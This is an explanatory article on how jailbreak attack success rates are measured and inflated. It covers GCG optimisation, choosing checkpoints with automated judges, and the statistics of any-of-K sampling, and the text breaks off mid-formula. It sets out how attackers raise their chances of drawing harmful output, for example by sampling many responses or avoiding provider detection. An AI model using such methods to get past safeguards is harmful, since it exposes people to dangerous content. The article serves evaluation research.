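# Choosing an optimised attack's best iteration with a judge: how selection inflates attack success rates and how to report them

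## Optimised attacks, checkpoints and judges

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but testing how well a model's refusals hold up requires many jailbreaks and a repeatable way of making them, so researchers have largely turned to programs that search for them automatically. In *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for such attacks, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) define the task as finding a prompt, for a given harmful goal, that makes the target model produce a response a judge accepts. The target model is the language model under attack, and the judge is the person, rule or other model that decides whether the attack succeeded.

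### The optimisation loop and its stand-in objective

An optimisation-based attack starts from a harmful request with some extra text attached, proposes many small changes to that text, scores each changed version, keeps the best one and repeats from there. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. By default it runs for 500 steps and tries 512 changes at each, so a single attack scores 256,000 candidates.

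The score in that loop does not measure whether a candidate succeeds. To find that out, researchers would have to have the target model write a response and a judge read it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), another benchmark, sets the response length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model needs one pass for each token. At that length, judging every candidate in a GCG run would take about 131 million passes, compared with the 256,000 that GCG uses. The verdicts would also give the search almost no guidance in the early steps, because nearly every candidate fails and so receives the same verdict.

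GCG therefore relies on a stand-in objective, a quantity that is cheap to compute and that ought to improve as success comes nearer. It is the probability that the target model begins its response with a fixed compliant opening, a short phrase that agrees to the request. Mazeika and colleagues write the loss, the number that the search pushes down, as

L = −log f(t | x),

where x is the adversarial prompt, t is the opening, and f(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to t after reading x. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 means a loss of about 6.9, and a probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.7.

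How good a stand-in is this? Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of the field's evaluation habits, think it a poor one. A model can produce the whole compliant opening and then recover, going on to a perfectly safe answer. It can also have its own way of agreeing to things, in which case the fixed opening is hard to force and the model looks sturdier than it is. The stand-in does carry some information: when Mazeika and colleagues attacked a model that they had specifically trained against GCG, the loss stayed high and the attack succeeded much less often. Within a single run the link seems looser. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges against human labels, found no clear connection between how far an attack had progressed and how harmful people rated the responses. (Those people saw only responses that an automated judge had already flagged,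 so the finding concerns how genuine the apparent successes were and leaves open how many there were.)

Some newer attacks drop the stand-in and use a judge inside the optimisation loop. GCG-REINFORCE, which builds on GCG, feeds the judge's score back into the search, so the score has already influenced every candidate before anyone selects one.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is the state of an attack after a given step, usually the text of the adversarial prompt at that point. A default GCG run produces 500 checkpoints, some possibly identical. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual protocol, in which researchers take only the last checkpoint, generate one response to it from the target model and give that response to the judge.

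Step 500 is only where the default budget runs out. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can reach substantial success rates in far fewer steps, and if a lower loss does not reliably mean a better attack, there is little reason to expect the last checkpoint to be the best. Researchers therefore have good reason to check the other 499 steps. Beyer and colleagues judge the prompt at every step in one of their experiments, and *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of prompt injection, reports results at several points along the search.

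Attacks that use no such loop over text also require choosing among candidates. Some researchers fine-tune a second language model, the attacker, to write adversarial prompts. Training produces a series of checkpoints, and someone has to choose among them. Each checkpoint is a saved set of weights, the numbers that determine how the attacker behaves, and it can produce a different prompt every time it runs.

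### Judges

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier names the wrong object, which is easy to check. A language model answers in free text, so someone has to read the answer and judge whether it fulfils the harmful request. Formally, a judge is a function J(R; P) that returns 1 if the response R fulfils the original request P and 0 if it doesn't.

Researchers disagree about what should count as success. Mazeika and colleagues accept a program that contains errors if the model was clearly trying to comply, because they want to measure the model's willingness separately from its skill. StrongReject, a scoring scheme from 2024, gives high scores only to responses that are specific and convincing. The two can score the same response differently even when both work as intended.

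The kind of judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry". If a response contains none of them, the rule records a success. Zou and colleagues evaluated GCG this way, and *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of nearly 90 jailbreak papers, found phrase matching to be the second most common method, with 23.1% of usage. The rule counts gibberish as a success because gibberish contains no refusal phrase. Chao and colleagues tested the rule on 300 examples, made up of 200 responses to jailbreaks, labelled by three experts, and 100 benign examples. It agreed with the reference labels 56% of the time.

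A classifier trained on labelled responses does better. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized open model, to decide whether a response is an instance of a harmful behaviour, given a description of that behaviour. Ready-made moderation filters are a weaker substitute. Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that they look for toxic language, and that a response can be toxic without answering the request or can answer it in neutral prose.

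Researchers can also prompt a capable general model to act as judge without training it. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, each with a suitable prompt, agreed with the reference labels on slightly more than 90% of the examples. Some of these judges return only a yes or no, while others return a graded score. JADES, for example, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, scores the response on each and adds up the results to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers need a threshold to count successes from a graded score, but they can use the score to rank two checkpoints even when both fall on the same side of the threshold.

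Mu ran six judges on the same 400 human-labelled responses. JADES matched the human labels in 92.3% of cases, StrongReject in 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier in 88.3%. The JADES figure warrants some caution because the work that proposed JADES also built that dataset, although JADES came first on a second dataset too. The HarmBench classifier had reached only 78.3% in the test by Chao and colleagues, where it flagged many of the benign examples. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the dataset, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that several well-known judges performed close to chance on the outputs of actual attacks.

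Human verdicts remain the reference for whether an attack succeeded, although the three experts in Chao and colleagues' test agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Judging all 500 checkpoints of an attack for each of 100 requests would mean reading 50,000 responses. At one minute per response, that would take a single reader 833 hours. It would cost about $23,000 at the $27.50 an hour that one team in the review by Ran and colleagues paid its annotators. Anyone who compares checkpoints by their success will therefore almost certainly use an automated judge.

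### The attack success rate

The usual summary of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the judge records a success. A test prompt is one harmful request from a benchmark. With n test prompts P₁ to Pₙ and one response Rᵢ to the attack on each,

ASR = (1/n) · [J(R₁; P₁) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)].

Take five test prompts and suppose the target model responds as follows.

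| Test prompt | Response of the target model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | 0 |
| 2 | Complies in detail | 1 |
| 3 | Agrees to help, then changes the subject | 0 |
| 4 | Complies in part | 1 |
| 5 | Refuses | 0 |

The judge recorded two successes in five, so the ASR is 40%. Other judges would give different ASRs for the same five responses. One that checks for a list of refusal phrases would probably have counted the third response as a success too, for an ASR of 60%. A strict judge that requires a complete answer would have rejected the fourth, for an ASR of 20%.

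The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the denominator of an ASR is normally the number of harmful requests, not the number of attacks. If the attacker makes 50 attempts at each request, the researcher has to decide how to combine the 50 verdicts into one, and that decision changes what the ASR measures. Mazeika and colleagues instead define ASR for a single harmful behaviour, as the share of the adversarial prompts written for it that succeed. With one adversarial prompt per behaviour, averaging over behaviours gives the same number as the formula above.

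### One attack per prompt, or one for all

Researchers can run the optimisation loop separately for each test prompt or once for the whole set. Chao and colleagues ran GCG separately for each of the 100 behaviours in their benchmark, optimising a different piece of added text each time. At 500 steps per run, this makes 50,000 checkpoints. Mazeika and colleagues measured twenty minutes per adversarial prompt for a model of 7 billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor, and at that rate the 100 runs would take about 33 hours. In Chao and colleagues' tests, GCG had an ASR of 80% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2.

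A universal attack is one text meant to work on many test prompts. The loop can search for one by scoring each change on a batch of requests and keeping the change that does best overall. People also write universal attacks by hand. The most popular template on a website for sharing hand-written jailbreaks scored 90% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2 in the same benchmark. The strongest attack that Chao and colleagues tested combines a universal template with a search for each prompt, and their query count excludes the queries used to prepare the universal part.

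The distinction between per-prompt and universal attacks matters when a judge is used to choose the checkpoint. With a per-prompt attack, the researcher chooses a checkpoint separately for each test prompt, based only on the judge's verdict or score for that prompt. With a universal attack, the researcher makes a single choice among checkpoints that each have their own ASR over the entire set.

### The highest of 500

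In an invented but ordinary case, a team optimises a universal attack for 500 steps and saves every checkpoint. It runs each one on the same 100 test prompts, collects one response per prompt and has an automated judge score them all. Most checkpoints have an ASR between 20% and 30%. The last one, step 500, gets 24%, and the highest, step 317, gets 36%. The team writes in its paper that the attack achieves an ASR of 36%.

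The judge did accept 36 of the 100 responses at step 317. But readers will take the figure as a forecast of how the attack would perform if reused on similar requests, and it is suspect as a forecast because the team used the same score to select step 317. Step 317 may be the strongest of the 500 attacks. It may also have drawn an unusually compliant set of responses from the target model, received more than its share of the judge's mistakes in its favour, or happened to suit these 100 requests. Any of these could put a checkpoint at the top of the list, and readers can't tell how much each contributed if the paper reports only the 36%.

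## Rules for choosing an iteration and what each one measures

The team with 500 checkpoints reported step 317 because that step had the highest judged ASR. If it had reported step 500, or the step with the lowest loss, its ASR would have been a different number and measured something different. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this by treating an ASR as an estimate of a true quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Comparing two ASRs with different estimands is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, and a larger sample would not make the comparison valid.

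The five usual rules are to take the last step, the step with the lowest loss, the first step the judge accepts, or the step with the highest judge score, or to count success at any step. They are easiest to compare on a per-prompt attack, where each test prompt P has its own run of T steps. Let xₜ be the adversarial prompt at step t, Lₜ its loss and Rₜ the target model's response to it. Pr[…] is a probability over new test prompts like those in the benchmark and over any randomness in the attack and the response.

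### Rules that need no judge

To use the last step, a researcher needs only a step budget, chosen beforehand. The estimand is

α(last) = Pr[J(R_T; P) = 1].

The corresponding attacker prepares the prompt in private, sends it once and accepts whatever response the model gives. After running the attack, the researcher generates and judges one response per test prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that generating the response takes less than 0.01% of the compute in a default GCG run.

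To use the lowest loss, the researcher looks back over the run and takes the step m at which Lₜ was smallest:

α(loss) = Pr[J(R_m; P) = 1].

This choice needs no extra computation because the search has already computed every Lₜ, and the attacker is the same as before. The chosen step can still be different. GCG always moves to the best of its 512 new candidates, even when all of them are worse than its current text. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) note in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that the loss can therefore rise from one step to the next.

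Either way, the result is a one-shot ASR, because each test prompt gets one response from a checkpoint that the researcher chose without looking at any response's outcome.

### Rules that use the judge

A researcher who stops at the first accepted step has the target model respond at every step, and the judge read each response, until the judge records a success. The test prompt counts as broken if that happens within the budget, so

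α(first) = Pr[J(Rₜ; P) = 1 for some t ≤ T].

This attacker tries each version on the target model as the search produces it and stops at the first answer that works. Stopping early can greatly reduce the computation for the whole attack. If every step had an independent 5% chance of success, the average run would end after 20 steps, when GCG would have scored about 10,000 candidates instead of 256,000. But if no version works for a test prompt, the attacker needs all 500 responses and verdicts on top of the full search.

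With the highest-score rule the researcher judges all T responses and keeps the step whose response scored highest. This works best with a graded judge. Write h for its score and c for the threshold for success. If the researcher reports the verdict on that same response from that same judge, then

α(highest) = Pr[maxₜ h(Rₜ; P) > c].

Under this rule, the attacker reads 500 answers and picks the one scored as most harmful. The highest score exceeds c exactly when at least one score does, so the estimand is the same as α(first) and the additional judging does not change the ASR. That judging yields a different adversarial prompt and a measure of how severe the worst response was.

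Counting success at any step skips the choice altogether. The researcher judges every response and records whether any of them succeeded:

α(any) = Pr[maxₜ J(Rₜ; P) = 1].

For a per-prompt attack, three of the five rules give the same number, the any-of-K ASR, in which a test prompt counts as broken if at least one of K = T attempts succeeds. The three rules no longer agree once the researcher draws a new response R′ from the chosen step s and scores that instead. The estimand is then Pr[J(R′ₛ; P) = 1], the probability that a text chosen because it worked before works again in a single attempt.

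The sampling study by Beyer and colleagues records these rules as a list of how many responses the attacker collects at each step. Standard GCG is (0, …, 0, 1), and judging every step once is (1, …, 1). They found no existing attack that collected more than one response from the same text, so they tried it, and the models' ranking by ASR changed. After 250 steps of GCG, with one response per test prompt, Gemma 3 1B had an ASR of 20% and Llama 3.1 8B had 37%. With 50 responses per prompt, Gemma had 87% and Llama had 79%.

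### When one text has to serve every prompt

With a universal attack the rules come apart. Suppose a team saves five checkpoints and judges one response from each on five test prompts.

| Step | Loss | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 300 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
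| 400 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The last step has an ASR of 20%. The lowest loss is at step 400, where the ASR is 0%. "First accepted" now needs a threshold for the whole set of prompts. If the team sets it at 40%, step 200 is the first to qualify, with an ASR of 40%. The highest judged ASR is 60%, at step 300. The attack succeeded on four of the five prompts at some step, so counting success at any step gives 80%.

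The 60% is a best-single ASR, the highest ASR that any one of K universal texts reaches. It is the relevant figure for an attacker who wants one text to post on a website or build into a tool. The 80% is relevant for an attacker who keeps all five texts and tries each on every request. If the five columns had come from five separate per-prompt runs, the team could have chosen a different row in each column, and all three judge-based rules would have given 80%.

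### The cost of judging every step

Beyer and colleagues note in their critique of evaluation habits that a default GCG run makes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes, which compute gradients. If each response is 500 tokens long, as they assume, generating one at every step adds 500 × 500 = 250,000 forward passes, which appears to roughly double the compute.

It is far less than that, because the passes differ greatly in size. To score a candidate, the model must process the altered text and the fixed opening again. To generate the next token of a response, it reuses its stored work on the earlier tokens and processes only one more. The sampling study counted arithmetic operations instead of passes and found that one GCG step takes as much computation as 92 responses of 256 tokens. A 500-token response at every step therefore adds only about 2% to the run. The judge also has to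 read those responses, which adds roughly another 4% if the judge has 13 billion parameters and the target model has 7 billion. For other attacks, the ratio of one step to one response ranged from 35 for PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, to 392 for the GCG variant that optimises a judge's score.

Wall-clock time may grow by more than these percentages, because generating text token by token uses the hardware poorly unless many responses are generated in parallel. A researcher can generate them in parallel by saving the checkpoints and producing all the responses afterwards. Beyer and colleagues collected their data this way, which let them test different rules on the same stored responses.

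An attacker's larger problem may be detection. GCG needs gradients, so whoever runs it has the weights of some model. If that model is also the target, the attacker can make 500 attempts on a private machine without anyone else seeing them. If the target is available only through a company's interface, the attacker has to send it 500 nearly identical requests, and Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider could easily filter this pattern. A one-shot ASR is closer to what such an attacker can expect.

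### The case for choosing by success

Selection inflates results, but requiring everyone to use the last step would often be a mistake, particularly in tests of a defence. Suppose GCG finds a working text at step 180 and then drifts away from it. Under the last-step rule, the researcher records a failure and credits the defence, whereas an attacker would have kept the text from step 180.

The lowest-loss rule can make a defence look stronger than it is in the same way. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG attacked Gemma 1.1 7B and found a text that raised the probability of the fixed compliant opening above 60%, close to the best the search could achieve, but the model still completed the response harmlessly. With a loss like this, even a perfect optimiser could finish on a text that doesn't produce a harmful response.

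The loss can also mislead in the other direction. In one run of their own attack against Llama 3 8B, the model's most likely response turned harmful at step 17. From then on, the loss on the fixed opening rose again, while randomly drawn responses became more harmful. Choosing the iteration with the lowest loss would have missed the later, stronger texts. This is a single run of an attack that optimises a judge's score rather than that loss, but it shows that a text can work well without making the expected opening likely.

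Sampling only one response can make a defence look stronger than it is. The sampling study tested a version of Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing even after a compliant opening. After 250 steps of GCG, its ASR was 4% with one response and 52% with 50. For a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, another defence, ASR rose from 2% to 11%. Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes, since every further response is another chance for one, but reporting the 4% alone would still give a very incomplete picture of what a persistent attacker can get.

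Results from different papers show gaps of a similar size. On Llama 2 7B, Geisler and colleagues report 32% for standard GCG with one response per test prompt, while Beyer and colleagues report 91% after judging each of 250 steps. Both used HarmBench requests, but the rule is probably not the only reason for the gap. When Beyer's team mishandled a single whitespace token, its figure fell from 91% to 63%.

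Much of the apparent benefit of choosing a good step may come from trying more often. The sampling study also compared different ways of dividing the same number of responses: all on the last text, evenly across the run, or on a block of steps near the end. Averaged over models and attacks, the differences were small. A researcher could apparently learn much the same about a persistent attacker by sampling 50 responses to the last text as by sampling one response to the text at each of 50 steps.

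An ablation by Geisler's team on 50 requests provides some evidence on the other side. The team changed the adversarial prompt at random at each step and used its judge-based objective to pick among the results. This beat standard GCG by a wide margin on Llama 3 8B, so good choices made up for an uninformed search. However, the team used the same objective within the search and to pick the final text, so the comparison doesn't show how much each use contributed.

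The case for selection is strongest for an attacker who needs one reliable text and has time to test many.

### 0.89 against 0.31

In 2023 Huang and colleagues published Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how randomly the target model picks its words, without changing the wording of the request. They reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues challenged this comparison.

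For GCG, Huang's team ran 500 steps on each test prompt, generated one response to the final text and judged it. The 0.31 is thus a one-shot ASR with the estimand

α(GCG) = Pr[J(R₅₀₀; P) = 1].

For their own method they used 49 settings and drew 8 responses under each, which makes 392 responses per test prompt. A scoring model picked the highest-scoring one, and the judge then decided whether that response was a success. In other words, they had a selection judge, which chooses, and a separate scoring judge, which supplies the reported result. The two were close relatives, since the team had trained them in the same way on different data from the same source. When Chouldechova's group tried both arrangements, using the separate scorer lowered the ASR only modestly compared with using the judge for both jobs. They therefore simplify the estimand to

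α(GE) = Pr[J(R; P) = 1 for at least one of the 392 responses R].

A test prompt on which the target model complies once in a hundred tries would probably count as a failure under the GCG protocol, but has a 98% chance of counting as a success under the other protocol (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). This difference could explain all, some or none of the gap between 0.89 and 0.31, and we can't determine how much from those two numbers alone.

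There are two ways to make the comparison fair. One, which Chouldechova's group suggests, is to give GCG the same number of chances by generating a response at 392 of its 500 checkpoints and counting a success at any of them. The other is to look at Generation Exploitation one response at a time. The group tested this on the same 100 test prompts with the 7B and 13B versions of the model, generating 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and moved away from it only at the highest temperatures, where the output is most random. The any-of-49 ASR rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others, and 49 tries are enough for many of those small chances to produce a success.

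GCG's 0.31 no longer looks like the weaker result when compared with 0.2. This only hints that the published conclusion should be reversed, because the figures come from separate experiments.

The same group found a similar mismatch in a study by Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods. Each method had about 50 attempts per request, while the baseline, the bare request with no attack, had one. When Chouldechova's group gave the bare requests 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, the ASR was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, with a different judge, and most had scored below 0.6. The 0.83 is partly due to mild test prompts, since some of the supposedly harmful requests were for information such as tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, anyone who reports an any-of-K ASR for a new attack should show, as the group advises, that it beats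 sending the bare request K times.

### The estimands, and two meanings of "Top-1"

Chouldechova and colleagues list six estimands that researchers all report as "ASR". In the table below, which adapts their notation, M(P) is a response of the target model to P, A is a set of attack texts, and a(P) is the test prompt with attack text a applied. The table uses s, the true success criterion, instead of the judge J because researchers want to know whether the attack actually worked.

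| Name | Estimand | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Pr[s(M(P); P) = 1] | One response, with no selection by outcome |
| Top 1 of K | Pr[maxₖ s(Mₖ(P); P) = 1] | At least one of K responses to the same prompt succeeds |
| Top 1 of a set of texts (transfer) | Pr[max over a in A of s(M(a(P)); P) = 1] | At least one text succeeds; the texts come from independent data |
| Top 1 of a set of settings | Pr[max over settings of s(M(P); P) = 1] | At least one generation setting succeeds, as in Generation Exploitation |
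| Best 1 (transfer, universal) | max over a in A of Pr[s(M(a(P)); P) = 1] | The success rate of the single best text on new prompts |
| Best 1 (in-sample, universal) | E[max over a in A of (1/n) Σᵢ s(M(a(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)] | The top score on the same n prompts that served to build the texts |

In the "Top" rows the maximum is inside the probability, so the best text can differ between test prompts, whereas the "Best" rows use one text for all of them. Any quantity that involves a maximum tends to grow with the number of options, K, so an ASR of this kind means little unless K is reported with it.

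The 36% for step 317 belongs in the last row if the team also optimised on those 100 prompts. That row gives the expected top score of a whole procedure with n prompts, and there may be no single text with that success rate. Step 317's success rate on new prompts can't exceed the value in the row above it, and may well be lower because the team may not have picked the best text.

The table has no row for a per-prompt GCG run that counts success at any step. The nearest is Top 1 of a set of texts, but that row is for texts from independent data, and GCG optimises each text on the same request it attacks. This is not a flaw in a per-prompt attack, since a real attacker would also optimise for the request they care about.

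Researchers use "Top-1" for two of these quantities. Chu and colleagues seem to use it for the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds, though their description is rather vague. The GPTFuzzer paper, which introduces an attack that generates jailbreak templates, uses it for the highest ASR that any single template reaches. In the example with five checkpoints, Top-1 would be 80% in the first sense and 60% in the second. Calling the first "any-of-K" and the second "best-single" avoids the ambiguity.

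Some published rules combine several of these choices. REINFORCE-GCG, the attack by Geisler and colleagues, returns its best step instead of its last, and the HarmBench judge provides the reward during the search and also scores the final result. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that alters a model's stored weights. It compares three judges at the first iteration where any of them gives an ASR of at least 70%. If no iteration qualifies, it uses the one with the highest ASR from any judge. For one model that was iteration 0, before the attack had changed anything, where one judge gave an ASR of 59.7% and the other two gave less than 4%.

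## What taking the maximum does when the judge makes no mistakes

Even if the judge is perfect, recording a success exactly when a response fulfils the request, a reported ASR can be far above the rate at which any single attack text works. There are two reasons for this. First, the any-of-K ASR is higher than the one-shot ASR because it allows more attempts. Second, if a team picks one universal checkpoint because it scored highest, that checkpoint's measured ASR tends to exceed its true ASR, because its high score was partly luck. Testing on many more prompts would remove most of this selection bias but would not change the any-of-K ASR.

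### Success in any of K attempts

Take one test prompt and suppose each response has probability p of being a success, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

Pr[at least one success in K attempts] = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each response succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of the 392 responses in Generation Exploitation succeeds is 0.98. With p = 0.001, it is 0.32. For K attempts, this chance is close to Kp while Kp is well below 1, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. As Kp grows, the chance levels off towards 1.

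In an optimisation run, each step has its own text and probability pₜ, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K). A bad step adds little but can't undo an earlier success, so the any-of-K ASR never falls as K grows. The formula assumes that responses vary. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token, the same text should get the same response every time, so the attacker gets a new attempt only by changing the text.

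The 0.98 is the right number for an attacker who has 392 attempts, but it is misleading if read as the reliability of a particular text. Suppose a per-prompt attack runs for 50 steps and every text has a 5% chance of working. The any-of-50 ASR is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the researcher resends the text that worked for each prompt, it works 5% of the time, because succeeding once doesn't change its chance of working.

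### The same one-shot ASR with different any-of-K ASRs

A benchmark contains many test prompts, and some are much easier to break than others. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a minimal model of this. Each prompt has its own success probability θ, and the ASR for K attempts is the average over prompts:

ASR(K) = E[1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ].

The one-shot ASR is only the average of θ, so it doesn't determine ASR(K). Here are three invented sets of 100 test prompts, all with a one-shot ASR of 20%.

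| Success probability per response | One-shot ASR | Any-of-49 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts at 100%, 80 at 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 15 prompts at 100%, 50 at 10%, 35 at 0% | 20% | 65% |
| 100 prompts at 20% | 20% | almost 100% |

Greedy decoding produces the first row, since every prompt either always succeeds or always fails. The second row takes the successes of five prompts that always succeeded and spreads them evenly over 50 prompts, so each succeeds on 10% of attempts. The average success rate stays the same, but 49 attempts are enough for nearly all 50 to succeed at least once.

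The same spreading of success explains why Chouldechova and colleagues saw the any-of-49 ASR climb with temperature on Llama 2 while the one-shot ASR mostly stayed near 0.2. Their histograms of per-prompt success probabilities for the 13B chat model show many prompts practically at zero at low temperatures and fewer at high ones. This explanation fits the 7B chat model less well, because its one-shot ASR also rose noticeably with temperature. Randomness seems to have made that model's single responses somewhat more harmful as well.

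The spread also shows in the group's ASR of 0.83 from sending unmodified requests 50 times. The corresponding one-shot ASR was 0.31 in the study by Chu and colleagues that supplied the requests. If every request had succeeded with probability 0.31, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. Instead 17% never did, so the probabilities must have been very unequal. The two figures come from different judges and perhaps different temperatures, and the main text of the group's paper attributes the 0.83 to the 7B version of the model, while its appendix describes running these requests on the 13B version. These discrepancies don't make a common success probability plausible.

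### Predicting the ASR for more attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the per-prompt probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large K the share of unbroken prompts is then approximately

1 − ASR(K) ≈ c · K^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β),

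where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. A small α means that many prompts have a success probability close to zero, and these hold the curve back.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the team uses in a simulation, the average success probability is 9%. The exact version of the formula gives an ASR of 41% for 10 attempts, 74% for 100 and 89% for 1,000. If every prompt had a success probability of 9%, the ASR would already be 61% after 10 attempts and almost 100% after 100. Applying 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ to the average p therefore exaggerates the effect of repetition, often badly.

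Since α differs between attacks, their ranking can depend on K. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher one-shot ASR than an attack that makes random surface changes to the request, but the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts. The team also predicted the ASR for 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method.

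Such predictions depend on the prompts that haven't yet been broken. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another study of repeated attacks, found that a single Beta distribution couldn't represent its data. Some prompts succeeded on nearly every draw, others only rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 draws. The study therefore added a group of prompts with a success probability of exactly zero. This group caps the predicted ASR at the share of prompts outside it, whereas the prediction would otherwise approach 100% with enough draws. Failing 100 times doesn't prove that a prompt's success probability is zero, because a prompt with a 3% success probability still fails 100 times in a row about once in 20.

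### More steps or more responses

An attacker with a limited amount of computing can buy more attempts by cutting the optimisation short. If a step costs C(step) and a response costs C(response), the attacker can choose any number of steps T and responses N for which

T · C(step) + N · C(response) ≤ B,

where B is the budget. The sampling study by Beyer and colleagues measured which split works best. The team ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and generated over 5 billion tokens in all. StrongReject scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

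The table compares the GCG results after 250 steps with those after five. The last row gives the compute in responses, counting each GCG step as 92 responses.

| Target model | 5 steps, 1 response | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 1 response | 250 steps, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
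| Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| Compute, in responses | 461 | 510 | 23,001 | 23,050 |

On the first three models, five steps with 50 responses beat 250 steps with one response, at about a forty-fifth of the compute. On the last model the two tied at 4%, and only the long run with many responses got much further. Optimisation was therefore worth something on all four models, although a single response hid most of its value. (The study's comparison of all five attacks gives different figures for GCG, such as 73% instead of 87% for Gemma with 50 responses, so the exact values shouldn't carry much weight.)

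Across attacks and models, sampling more responses raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute, or reached the same ASR with up to 100 times less compute. Sampling 100 to 200 responses was the most efficient way to match the harm that standard attacks achieve. For higher levels of harm, the best number was close to 500, the most tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

Repeated sampling raises the ASR a lot even without an attack. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 12% with one response to the bare request, 31% with 10, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. If every prompt had the same 12% chance of success on each response, the ASR would have reached 72% after 10 responses, so these prompts, too, must differ widely in their chance of success.

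Optimising the text took a lot of computation but achieved little, because GCG mainly reduced the share of refusals. The scores fell into rough clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. Once the model had stopped refusing, the chance that its answer was harmful barely changed during the run, except on the Llama 2 model. Beyer's team expected this of an objective that rewards only a compliant opening, but the GCG variant that optimises a judge's score behaved in much the same way, and the team can't explain why.

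For several attacks, later texts were hardly better than the first one. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently over the run. AutoDAN and BEAST, two attacks that search without gradients, each improved on just one of the four models. AutoDAN had little room to improve on two others because its hand-written starting texts already worked well on them. These were per-prompt attacks, but if the checkpoints of a universal attack are also about equally good, the one with the highest score is ahead mostly by luck.

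### The highest score among equal checkpoints

Suppose a universal attack has K checkpoints, each with a true ASR of 30%. A team runs each one on 100 test prompts, with one response per prompt, and the judge is still perfect. The standard error of a measured ASR is

σ = √(0.30 · 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

so about two thirds of the checkpoints will score between 25% and 35%. A single checkpoint has only about a 2% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true value, which here means above 39%. Among 500 independent checkpoints, the chance that none of them does so is about 1 in 100,000.

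To find the expected top score, write each measured ASR as 0.30 + σZₖ, where Zₖ is approximately a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Because all the checkpoints have the same true ASR, the highest score belongs to the one with the largest Zₖ, and

E[highest measured ASR] = 0.30 + σ · z_K, where z_K = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)].

If the Zₖ are independent, the largest is below x only when all K are, which has probability Φ(x)ᴷ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single one is below x. The average of that distribution is z_K. As *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, it has no simple exact formula, so people compute it numerically. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

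z_K ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴.

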